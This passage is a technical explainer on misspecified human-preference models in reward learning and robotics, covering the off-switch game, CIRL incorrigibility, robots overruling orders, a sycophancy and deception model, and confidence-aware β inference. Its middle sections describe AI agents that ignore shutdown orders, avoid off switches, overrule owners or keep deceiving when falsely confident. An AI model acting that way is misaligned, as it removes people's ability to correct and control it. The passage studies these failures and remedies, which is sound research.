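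The reason is easiest to see when someone hardly cares whether they get tea or coffee. If tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee, a person with β = 1 picks tea 50.25% of the time, and if it is worth 0.01 less, 49.75%. A change of half a percentage point in how often they pick tea therefore reverses the inferred order. Hong and colleagues would count this as a small error, because the two rewards differ by only 0.02. Skalse and Abate count it as the largest possible error, because they divide each reward by its own size before comparing them. Their measure suits a machine that will optimise only the inferred reward, which may then do exactly the opposite of what the person wants. The measure is too severe for a machine that weighs tea against something the person cares about a lot.

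Excluding very small rewards does not help, because a reward can contain large numbers that cancel out without affecting behaviour. These numbers also explain why a slightly wrong discount factor can be so harmful. Suppose someone can walk straight home or stop at a shop on the way, and the machine's model of them multiplies later rewards by 0.99 at each step. Adding 990 to the reward for reaching the shop and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for going home from there leaves the modelled value of stopping unchanged, since 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. But if the correct factor is 0.98, the same change makes stopping worth 10 more. Larger numbers can make this error arbitrarily large, however close the two factors are.

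Errors about how the world responds to actions work the same way. On a slippery grid, a move to the right might be equally likely to end right, up-right or down-right. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as −1 for right and 2 for each diagonal, so a machine cannot tell the two rewards apart by watching someone on this grid. On a grid without slipping, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

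Hong and colleagues derived limits on the divergence for these same two kinds of error, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. But the limits are very loose. With the grid worlds' five actions, discount rate of 0.98 and top reward of 3, they allow a divergence of up to 500 nats for a person who really discounts at 0.97. The more important difference is that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward. When only the goal's value is unknown, a machine cannot add 990 in one place and subtract 1,000 in another. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best fit, and they call strong log-concavity a "rather opaque condition".

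In the shop example, a Bayesian machine would be uncertain rather than falsely confident. Its uncertainty about the amount that cancels out would come entirely from the prior. If the prior gives that amount a standard deviation of 10 instead of allowing 1,000, the mistake in the discount rate typically shifts the value of stopping by about 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, where a single bad pair of rewards rules out a guarantee. They suggest applying it only to a set of rewards that very probably contains the true one.

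The guarantees are stronger if the machine only needs to find the best action. Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann model then identifies the best action for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best one most often, however their mistakes are distributed. This does not hold for a model that assumes a perfect demonstrator. The Boltzmann result requires a reward flexible enough to reproduce all the choice probabilities, which a single set of scores could not do for the three answers. Villin and colleagues obtain a milder bound by assuming that some reward near the true one explains the expert's behaviour. Under that assumption, the learned reward does about as well in new environments as the expert does, apart from estimation error.

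### Normal noise fitted by a logistic model

Decades earlier, econometricians had studied one kind of misspecification, in which the noise has a different shape from the one the model assumes. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a reply's accuracy and brevity. For each comparison of two replies, x lists the differences in their features, w lists the true weights, and V = w·x is the true difference in reward. The person picks the first reply with probability q(V). The engineer doesn't know the curve q and fits a logistic curve instead.

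Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which the fitted weights still approach a multiple of the true ones. The main condition is that, among comparisons with the same V, the average of each feature difference is a straight-line function of V. This is true, for instance, when the feature differences follow a multivariate normal distribution. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended the result to any curve and to any fitting method that minimises a convex loss, provided the average loss has a proper minimum.

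To see why this works, take feature differences that average zero. The logistic fit chooses weights b that make the average of (q(V) − σ(b·x))·x equal to zero, which is one equation for each weight. Try b = k·w, a multiple of the true weights. The bracket then depends on x only through V, so each feature difference can give way to its average for that V, which is a constant times V. All the equations reduce to the same one:

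average of (q(V) − σ(k·V))·V = 0.

A single number k can solve it, and because the log-likelihood is concave, the fit has no other solution.

It took a long time to establish that k is positive. If k were negative, the fit would reverse every preference. Chang, Park and Yan (2025), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, found that neither Ruud nor Li and Duan had ruled out a negative k. They prove that k is positive under Ruud's conditions and some standard technical assumptions if, for any difference in reward, people pick the better option at least half the time.

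For example, suppose the differences in accuracy and brevity are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their true weights are 0.8 and 0.6. If the person's noise is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, the logistic weights approach 1.36 and 1.02. Both are 1.70 times their true values, so accuracy still counts for a third more than brevity. The multiple depends on how noisy the choices are. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, points out that fitted weights vary inversely with the spread of the noise, and that omitting a relevant feature unrelated to the others adds to the noise and so lowers the remaining weights.

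Ruud himself called such conditions on the features "too restrictive to be generally applicable", as quoted in Stoker's *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients* (1984). A dataset in which each pair of replies differs in only one feature violates the condition used here. Suppose the true weights are 1 for accuracy and 3 for brevity, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and every difference is one unit. People then pick the more accurate reply 84.1% of the time and the briefer one 99.87% of the time. The logistic model matches both figures exactly, with weights of 1.67 and 6.61.

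The fitted ratio of the weights is therefore 3.96 instead of 3. The system would choose a reply that is one unit briefer over one that is 3.5 units more accurate, although people would usually prefer the more accurate one. The engineer could detect the problem by adding pairs that differ in both features, because the logistic model would then no longer fit perfectly.

*A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) shows how far off the ratios can be when the condition fails, but only for least squares, not for logistic models. Ruud later proposed weighting the observations to make the features look normally distributed, but this cannot work when each feature takes only a few values. Stoker's method recovers the ratios without assuming a noise curve. It uses the covariance between people's choices and a function of the features' distribution, so it too needs features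 that vary continuously.

All these results also require the choice probability to depend on the features only through V. Attention can vary with the size of the difference in reward, because that only changes the shape of the curve q, but it can't vary between pairs with the same difference, as it did for the three answers.

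## A robot that stops deferring because it is sure

A falsely confident robot may also stop letting people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot whose only goal is to benefit the human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it is unsure of U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

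### What a veto is worth

Suppose the human knows U and always decides correctly. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Without asking, the robot can only act if its average estimate of U is positive and switch off if it is not. So

gain from waiting = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0).

When the average estimate is positive, the gain is the expected loss that the veto prevents. It is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. If the robot's posterior for U is normal with a positive mean μ and standard deviation s, the gain is

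s·φ(μ/s) − μ·Φ(−μ/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−μ/s) is the posterior probability that the action is harmful.

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected gain from asking is 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is about one hundred-millionth. If asking lowers utility by 0.01, the first robot asks and the second acts. The calculation doesn't use the true U, so the second robot acts even if U is really −1, and the human loses 1 instead of the 0.01 lost by asking.

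Repeated labels can make the robot sure enough to stop deferring without changing its estimate. If a file contains every label ten times, a posterior standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.32, and the gain from waiting falls from 0.083 to 0.00007.

The lawn robot's posterior is both too narrow and in the wrong place. Faced with a 4-minute detour, it expects crossing to gain its owner 1 minute, because it puts the lawn's cost at 3 minutes instead of 6, but crossing really loses 2. With a roughly normal posterior, its value for asking first is:

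| Choices watched | Posterior standard deviation | Gain the robot expects from asking | Real gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 minutes | 1.6 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 40 | 0.36 minutes | 0.016 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 400 | 0.11 minutes | less than a billionth of a second | 2 minutes |

If an answer takes one second of the owner's time, the robot asks after observing 10 choices but not after observing 40, so the extra data makes the robot worse for its owner.

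### Allowing for human error

People sometimes press the wrong button, and a robot that knows this has less reason to wait. For a normal posterior, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

gain from waiting = s² × (average slope of the human's choice curve) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The choice curve gives the probability that the human lets the action go ahead at each value of U. When the curve is steep, the human's decision depends strongly on U and so carries information about it. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if the off switch were pressed at random.

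Here is the gain for a posterior mean of 1, with a perfectly rational human and with a Boltzmann human whose β is 1:

| Posterior standard deviation | Rational human | Boltzmann human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | almost 0 | −0.26 |

A robot should defer to a noisy human only if it is very unsure of the reward. If it is certain, it should defer only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where refusing to defer is sensible, in which a car driving a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot whose posterior is too narrow applies the same reasoning to a competent adult and treats that adult's objections as noise.

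*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't fix this by making every robot very unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when the variance of its belief matched that of the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

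It also matters that the game lasts only one round. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a LessWrong post, considers a robot with 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. It does better for the human by staying on and proposing the other action, so it ignores the instruction. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", removes this conflict. The post also notes that a household robot would be useless if it asked before touching each mug or cushion, so some downside to asking is unavoidable.

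### Disobeying orders for the owner's good

The robot in the off-switch game starts with a belief about U, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to form its beliefs from the orders it receives. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and only the human knows the weights. At each step the human orders an action, usually but not always the best one. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best by that estimate, even if the human ordered a different one.

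With the right model, a robot that acts on its posterior mean gets at least as much expected reward as one that always obeys, because obeying is one of the options it compares. In the long run it learns the weights and follows an order only when the order is optimal. Its advantage is eventually largest with the most error-prone humans, but takes longer to appear with them because their orders are noisier evidence.

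Misspecification can reverse this advantage. If the robot uses maximum likelihood, a wrong β again only rescales the weights. But it can change the actions of a robot that uses the posterior mean, because β determines how much the orders count relative to the prior, which does not rescale with the weights.

Using the wrong features is worse. Milli and colleagues simulated people choosing among ten actions described by ten features. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it would have with the right model, but still outperformed a robot that always followed orders. When features were missing from the model, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards including too many features.

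An extreme case shows why missing features cause disobedience. If a robot describes ten actions by a single feature, only the action with the most or the least of that feature can ever look best to it. If the human cares about something unrelated, only about one order in five will be for one of those two actions, and the robot will overrule the rest.

Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have taken the same action. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features nearly always would, so if too few actions match, the robot keeps obeying permanently. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when no features were missing.

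The test catches only orders that make no sense on their own. With ten actions, a robot that lacks one of the ten features passes every time, because with nine features each of the ten actions is still best under some set of weights. The lawn robot would pass too, because a small penalty for crossing the lawn explains an order to cross it, and a large penalty explains an order to take the path.

### An error the robot gives no probability

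The off-switch game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can invalidate the game's safety argument even when the robot is uncertain.

In Carey's example, an unknown θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky route is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe route is worth 1. In one robot in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot computes 2 + 52θ. It calculates that the risky route is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human orders. The human therefore gets −50 in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the average per game. The other games yield at most 2 each, so the average is negative however the human plays.

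An off switch does not help if the robot is free to ignore it. The faulty robot values shutdown at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more under every reward it considers, so it sees no reason to stop even when it is completely unsure of θ. It assigns the correct reward zero probability, and no instruction can raise that probability.

Carey then tries some repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe route first and then shut down any robot that disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But a robot that can avoid the place where the switch works will do so. A large reward for shutting down makes even the sound robots shut down, so the average is zero. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expected from carrying on works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that reward.

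The earlier theorems assume a correct posterior, so they do not cover these games. Carey also objects that testing how well the robot predicts orders can miss errors. If the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, the robot predicts the human's orders perfectly and then carries out the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

The probabilities in these examples are illustrative, so the examples show that such failures can happen, but not how often. One commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that a more cautious model would avoid them, and suggests nonparametric models, modified Bayesian updating, and a prior that includes many different models. An adviser on the post adds that, as far as they know, CIRL's inventors never thought it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions.

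A small calculation supports the reply. Suppose the faulty robot gives some probability to having the sign wrong and thinks people order a shutdown by mistake once in 200 times. A shutdown order is then strong evidence of the sign error, because otherwise the order would have to be a mistake. The robot obeys if its prior probability of the sign error was above about 0.6%.

However, the programmers have to anticipate that error, or a class of errors that includes it. Carey argues that reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable, and that the shortcuts engineers use instead can contain errors. Carey prefers a small shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, combined with a robot that has no incentive to remove it. The module would have to work even if the prior, the reward and the list of actions were all wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within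 CIRL but does not construct one.

### Why a sure robot stops collecting data

As a machine's posterior narrows, it expects to learn less from each new answer. After n choices at one detour length, the lawn robot expects about 1/(2n) nats of information from the next choice, which is about 0.05 nats after 10 choices and 0.001 after 400.

The information relevant to its decision disappears much faster. After 40 choices, the robot thinks there is about a 0.25% chance that the path is better than crossing when the detour takes 4 minutes. After 400, it puts the chance below one in a billion billion. An answer can only remove uncertainty that the robot has, so the robot expects to learn almost nothing from one about which way to go.

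Stopping there saves time if the posterior is right, but if it is wrong, the robot gives up the data that could have corrected it. If asking questions had no drawback, the lawn robot would keep asking about detours close to its current estimate and would eventually learn the true detour penalty. When each question has a drawback, the robot stops before it gets that far.

### Trusting an expert who is often wrong

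Confidence can also lead a learner to the wrong source of data. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025), a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. It also sees what an expert earns, but not which action the expert chose. The learner assumes the expert always chooses the best action. If the expert does not, the learner's posterior concentrates on the KL-closest world, and the learner can end up "confidently wrong".

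For example, suppose machine A pays out 80% of the time and machine B 10%. The learner considers only this world and another, in which A pays out 10% of the time and B 50%. If the expert plays each machine half the time, the expert wins 45% of the time. A learner that trusts the expert to always play the better machine expects a win rate of 80% in the true world and 50% in the other, so 45% fits the wrong world much better. After 100 of the expert's results, the learner typically favours the wrong world by about 5 trillion to 1, and it plays B.

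A learner that allowed for an expert who picks the better machine only half the time would expect wins of 45% in the true world and 30% in the other, and would correctly identify the true world. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that if the expert errs rarely enough, the true world still matches the results most closely, and the learner only learns more slowly. An adversarial expert can do more damage by imitating the results of a chosen false world.

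In one experiment, the learner had 500 candidate worlds with 20 actions each, and an expert who chose the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. At each step, the learner updated on either its own result or the expert's, choosing the one it expected to be more informative about the best action. The trusting learner kept losing heavily. A learner that also inferred how the expert behaved came to rely on its own results instead. When the best action was rewarded in the same way in every candidate world, the expert's results carried no information and all the learners did about equally well.

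This remedy works partly because the learner sees its own payoffs. In the slot-machine example, B wins 10% of the time instead of the expected 50%, so about 80 plays are enough to cancel the evidence from 100 expert results. The lawn robot gets no such correction, because crossing saves the 4 minutes it expected and none of its measurements show how much the owner minded. The remedy also assumes that the expert's habits stay fixed and that the expert cannot invent results.

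### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

A learner whose actions affect its data can settle into a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept the economists Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. Its belief is then the best available fit to the data its behaviour produces, and its behaviour is optimal given that belief.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Their agent can either agree or give an honest correction, and it wants approval. Its model has a single unknown, θ. It assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent users who like both. If it agrees a fraction a of the time, its best-fitting value is

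θ = a × (real approval rate for agreeing) + (1 − a) × (1 − real approval rate for honesty).

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 70%. An agent that always agrees settles on θ = 0.6, concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest settles on θ = 0.3 and stays honest. Both are in equilibrium, and which equilibrium an agent reaches depends on whether it agrees more or less than two-thirds of the time. The sycophantic agent correctly predicts how often users approve of agreement, the only action it takes, so no test on its own data will expose its error about honesty.

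If users approve of both actions less than half the time, neither habit lasts, because each makes the other look better. In this model, honesty is the only lasting behaviour if users approve of it more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. Xu and colleagues contrast this with an agent that has correct beliefs, which is honest whenever honesty gets more approval. This contrast overstates the role of the faulty model, because an agent with a separate unknown for each action could also keep agreeing forever if it started out pessimistic about honesty and never tried it.

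Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions. This shows that the models behave as the theory describes, but it doesn't establish that they hold a belief with one unknown.

Their model of deception includes an agent that experience cannot correct. If successful deception is worth 10, honesty 4 and getting caught −20, deception is better than honesty only when the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If the real chance is 50% but the agent's model allows at most 10%, its belief settles at 10% and it keeps deceiving, however often it gets caught. If its model allows higher values, it learns to stop by trying deception.

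The feedback can make an error worse, though it does not always do so. Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, study an evaluator who has a fixed, wrong belief about someone's ability and learns from results how much that person's effort achieves. If the evaluator overestimates ability, the results are worse than expected, and the evaluator concludes that effort achieves little. The evaluator then assesses the person less closely, which weakens their incentive to work and makes the evaluator still more pessimistic. This cycle can turn even a small error about ability into a large error about effort.

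If the evaluator underestimates ability instead, they attribute good results to unusually effective effort. They assess the person more closely, which reduces the error about effort but does not remove it. Echenique and Li find that closer assessment brings the stable beliefs nearer to the truth in both cases.

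## Robot arms that treat a poor fit as a reason for doubt

A robot whose reward model lacks a feature its owner cares about tends to misread the owner's orders and overrule them. One remedy is to infer β together with the reward. When none of the rewards the robot considers explains what a person does, the inferred β falls, and the robot treats the behaviour as weak evidence about the reward. Interpreted this way, β measures how well the robot's model fits the person rather than how careful the person is.

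*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to robot arms that people correct by pushing. For instance, a person might push an arm carrying a cup away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. If the push also lowers the cup, an ordinary learner infers that the person wants the cup nearer the table. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations.

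### One push, two rewards and two values of β

The robot computes a joint posterior over pairs of a reward R and a value of β:

posterior(R, β) ∝ prior(R, β) × P(push, given R and β).

Adding up the probabilities of the pairs that share a reward gives the reward posterior. Bobu and colleagues give every candidate reward vector a length of 1, because a low β would otherwise have the same effect as a small reward.

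Suppose the robot considers two rewards, one for keeping the cup near the table and one for keeping it away from a laptop. The person can push the arm down, up, away from the laptop or away from their own body. Under the table reward, pushing down is worth 1, pushing away from the body is worth 0.3 because it lowers the cup a little, and the other pushes are worth 0. Under the laptop reward, pushing away from the laptop is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. β is either 5 or 0.1, and the four pairs start with equal probability. The person then pushes the arm away from their body:

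| Reward | β | Probability of this push | Posterior probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 5 | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Laptop | 5 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Table | 0.1 | 24.9% | 47.2% |
| Laptop | 0.1 | 24.4% | 46.1% |

With β = 5, the push is improbable under both rewards, so 93% of the posterior probability moves to β = 0.1. At that value, both rewards predict nearly random pushes, so the push barely distinguishes them. The probability of the table reward rises only from 50% to 53%, and a second push of the same kind lowers it to 51%. A robot with β fixed at 5 would give the table reward a probability of 81% after the first push and 95% after the second.

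This caution also slows learning from corrections that the robot can explain. A push straight down raises the probability of the table reward to 83% when the robot infers β, but to 99% when β is fixed at 5.

The doubt fades with more data, because the joint posterior still concentrates on the best-fitting pair of reward and β. At β = 0.1, the table reward makes each push away from the body about 2% more probable than the laptop reward does, and after 100 such pushes the table reward's probability is 91%. If the lower β were 0.01, the smallest value that Bobu and colleagues use for demonstrations, that probability would be 56%. The reward posterior would stay at the prior only at β = 0.

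### Twelve people and a coffee cup

To test the method on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's model used three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The method compared 19 combinations of feature weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, using 1,500 sampled paths to approximate the set of all possible paths.

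When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations individually gave the correct reward a high β. Two people came too close to the laptop, so the best β for all 12 demonstrations together was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the good ones. The robot still identified the right reward. When people instead tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the posterior stayed spread over all the rewards at the lowest values of β.

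A low β can also occur when the robot's model includes the relevant feature but defines it awkwardly. The robot measured closeness to the table by summing the distances along the whole path, so the best path drops to the table immediately. People lowered the cup gradually, and a single demonstration did not clearly identify the reward, although all 12 together did.

### Measuring wasted effort

A full joint update is too slow for a robot that has to react while someone is pushing it. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from wasted effort:

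β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. With seven joints and λ = 1, a push of size 5 gives β = 7/(2 × 16), or 0.22, if a push of size 3 would have had the same effect on the features. A nearly direct push of size 3.1 with that same effect gives β = 5.7.

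The robot then converts β into a probability that one of its known features explains the push. To calibrate this step, the team recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct, and varied which features the robot knew. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). The update to each feature's weight is

new weight = old weight − step size × s × change in the feature,

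where s lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the probability that the robot can explain the push. At s = 0 the weights do not move.

The main study had another 12 participants, none of whom had used the robot before. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants used both the new method and a version with β fixed, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed everyone which path to teach the robot, so the true objective was the same for all participants.

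| Measure | Robot knew the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret (difference in features from the desired path) | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | lower with β inferred (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | no significant difference (p = 0.16) | less with β inferred (p = 0.0025) |

The evidence is probably somewhat weaker than these p-values imply. The main tests have 187 degrees of freedom, close to the 192 recorded rounds, but only 12 people produced those rounds. In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with β inferred. The published p-value for that result is 0.0046, but the F statistic and degrees of freedom printed with it give about 0.02. They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a push it can't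 explain doesn't learn what the push was for.

### Forecasting where someone will walk

Bobu and colleagues took the idea of β as confidence from work on drones that fly near people. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, model a pedestrian as a Boltzmann chooser who prefers short routes to a goal. After each step the drone updates its belief over about ten values of β and averages its forecasts over that belief.

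For example, suppose the person picks one of eight directions for each one-metre step towards a distant goal. At β = 10 the model gives the direct step a probability of 90%, and at β = 0.05 only 13%. A single step at right angles to the goal is about 3,000 times as likely at the lower value. The forecast then spreads almost evenly in all directions, and the drone gives the person more room.

Between steps, Fisac and colleagues also move the belief slightly back towards uniform, so that old observations count for less than they would in an ordinary posterior. This lets the drone regain confidence after a detour and keeps the belief about β from becoming hard to change as data accumulates.

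The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, comparing inferred β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people stepped round a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the version that inferred β generally kept farther away from them and reached its own goal sooner. When they walked to an unknown goal, it kept about as far away as the other versions did and finished several seconds faster. The drone accepted plans with an estimated collision risk of up to 1%, but it used the highest risk at any single moment as the risk for the whole flight, which is optimistic.

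Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, analysed the method's safety further and flew a small drone in the same space as a pedestrian. They describe forecasts that "degrade gracefully" when someone moves unexpectedly. The approach also works with forecasts from a neural network. In one driving scene from *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a car pulls out early at a stop sign, but the network predicts that it will stay put like the cars around it. A vehicle approaching at 21 metres per second detects the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line if it tracks its confidence in the network. Without that tracking, it detects the danger at 5.83 metres and crashes despite braking as hard as it can.

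Wide forecasts can make a robot too cautious in a crowded room. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) infer β and the goal jointly on a graphics processor, about 125 times a second for one person. They tested a wheeled robot among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. At first the forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot was too cautious, so the team excluded sudden fast movement by anyone standing still from the forecasts. They also saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour.

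### What to do with the doubt

A robot forecasting a pedestrian's movement soon sees whether it was wrong, but a robot learning a reward usually has to ask someone. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) studied a simulated arm that helps a person steer it to a goal. When an expert steered towards a goal missing from the robot's list, the posterior probability of one listed goal quickly went to 1, because Bayes' theorem only compares the listed goals with one another. Yet the estimated β stayed low for all of them. An assistant relying on the posterior would have taken full control and headed for the wrong goal. Zurek and colleagues instead set the person's share of control to 1/β, or to 1 if β is below 1, so the person kept full control. The robot then asked for demonstrations and added the new goal to its list.

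A single β can't show which feature caused the poor fit. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. Only the product of a feature's β and its weight affects behaviour, so a person who does not care about the laptop and one who cares but pays it no attention give the same demonstrations. The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It tells the person which features these are and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

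A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with pairwise comparisons. Before asking, the robot discards what it had inferred about the poorly taught features and gives them a flat prior. In simulations, the paths it chose after five questions earned 13% more reward on average than those chosen by a standard method that kept the misleading posterior. In a study with 12 people, both the flat prior and naming the doubtful feature helped significantly. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features in that study, so it did not test the robot's ability to diagnose them. In the simulations, a wrong diagnosis made the robot discard good information.

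### A wrong reward that fits well

All these methods rely on wrong rewards fitting badly, but sometimes one fits well. In another test by Bobu and colleagues, people again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Paths that did not stay clear of the laptop gave a low β, so more varied demonstrations can expose the error. Bobu and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as the set of candidate rewards grows, because some reward will then explain almost any single input. They add that a low β does not show whether a feature is missing or the Boltzmann model itself is wrong.

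Inferring β doesn't help with the three unevenly judged answers either. If the engineer fixes the gap between the best and worst answers at 1 and fits a common β, the result is β = 1.11, with B worth 1, A worth 0.89 and C worth 0. This is the earlier fit in different units. On the same scale, the true rewards fit best at β = 0.95, so the wrong order gets the higher β. Calibrating β in advance on known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues did, would only rescale the scores and leave B first.

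A posterior predictive check can detect this kind of misfit. The engineer draws rewards from the posterior, simulates a new dataset from each draw, and compares some statistic of the simulated data with its value in the real data. The result depends on the statistic. With 500 comparisons split equally, and real votes in exactly their expected proportions, three choices give:

| Statistic | Real data | Simulated data (mean ± standard deviation) | Gap in standard deviations |
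|---|---|---|---|
| Total wins for A | 200 | 200 ± 12 | 0 |
| B's win rate against C | 88.1% | 75.2% ± 4.3 points | 3.0 |
| Log odds summed round the loop | 2.0 | 0 ± 0.29 | 6.8 |

The first statistic is useless because the fit reproduces each answer's total wins. The second detects the problem, but the simulated win rates vary partly because each dataset uses a different draw of the rewards. Every draw has a loop total of zero, so the third statistic avoids that extra variation and is in effect a Bayesian version of the cycle test.

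The same kind of check can detect repeated labels if the file records who gave each answer. If 73% of independent answers favour one option, an annotator's ten answers will all agree about 4% of the time, so the model predicts about four such annotators in 100, whereas the duplicated file has 100.

A failed check shows the engineer that the model is wrong, but not why it is wrong or which answer is best. If judges compare A and B only with C, the model passes even a check on every pair's win rate while still ranking B first.

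## A regression that ordinary Bayes gets wrong, and tempered posteriors

An engineer who knows that a noise model is wrong, but not how to fix it, can still make the machine learn less from each choice. A tempered posterior does this by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

tempered posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × likelihood(choices, given R)^η

Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. For values in between, n choices count as ηn choices. The kitchen robot whose owner picked tea 73 times out of 100 reached odds of 59,000 to 1 that tea was worth 1 more than coffee. With η = 0.1, the odds would be 3 to 1. Statisticians also call a tempered posterior a fractional or power posterior, and Jewson notes that they have mostly used powers below one, to guard against overconfidence.

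The power multiplies every candidate's log-likelihood by the same number, so the best-fitting candidate stays the same. As data accumulates, the log odds between two rewards grow in the same direction but η times as fast. With a fixed η, the posterior therefore approaches a normal curve with the same centre as the ordinary posterior and 1/η times its variance. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, credit earlier work with the proof and then study powers that depend on the data.

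### Why a lower η is not a lower β

Lowering η and lowering β both make a machine less sure, and some authors call each of them an inverse temperature. But they do different things to the lawn robot, which assumed β = 1 when its owner's β was 0.25. After 400 choices between the lawn and a 2-minute detour, the results are:

| Assumed β | η | Factor for each choice of the path, if the lawn's cost is w | Centre | 95% interval |
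|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | σ(w − 2) | 3 minutes | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | σ(w − 2)^0.25 | 3 minutes | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | σ(0.25 × (w − 2)) | 6 minutes | 5.1 to 6.9 |

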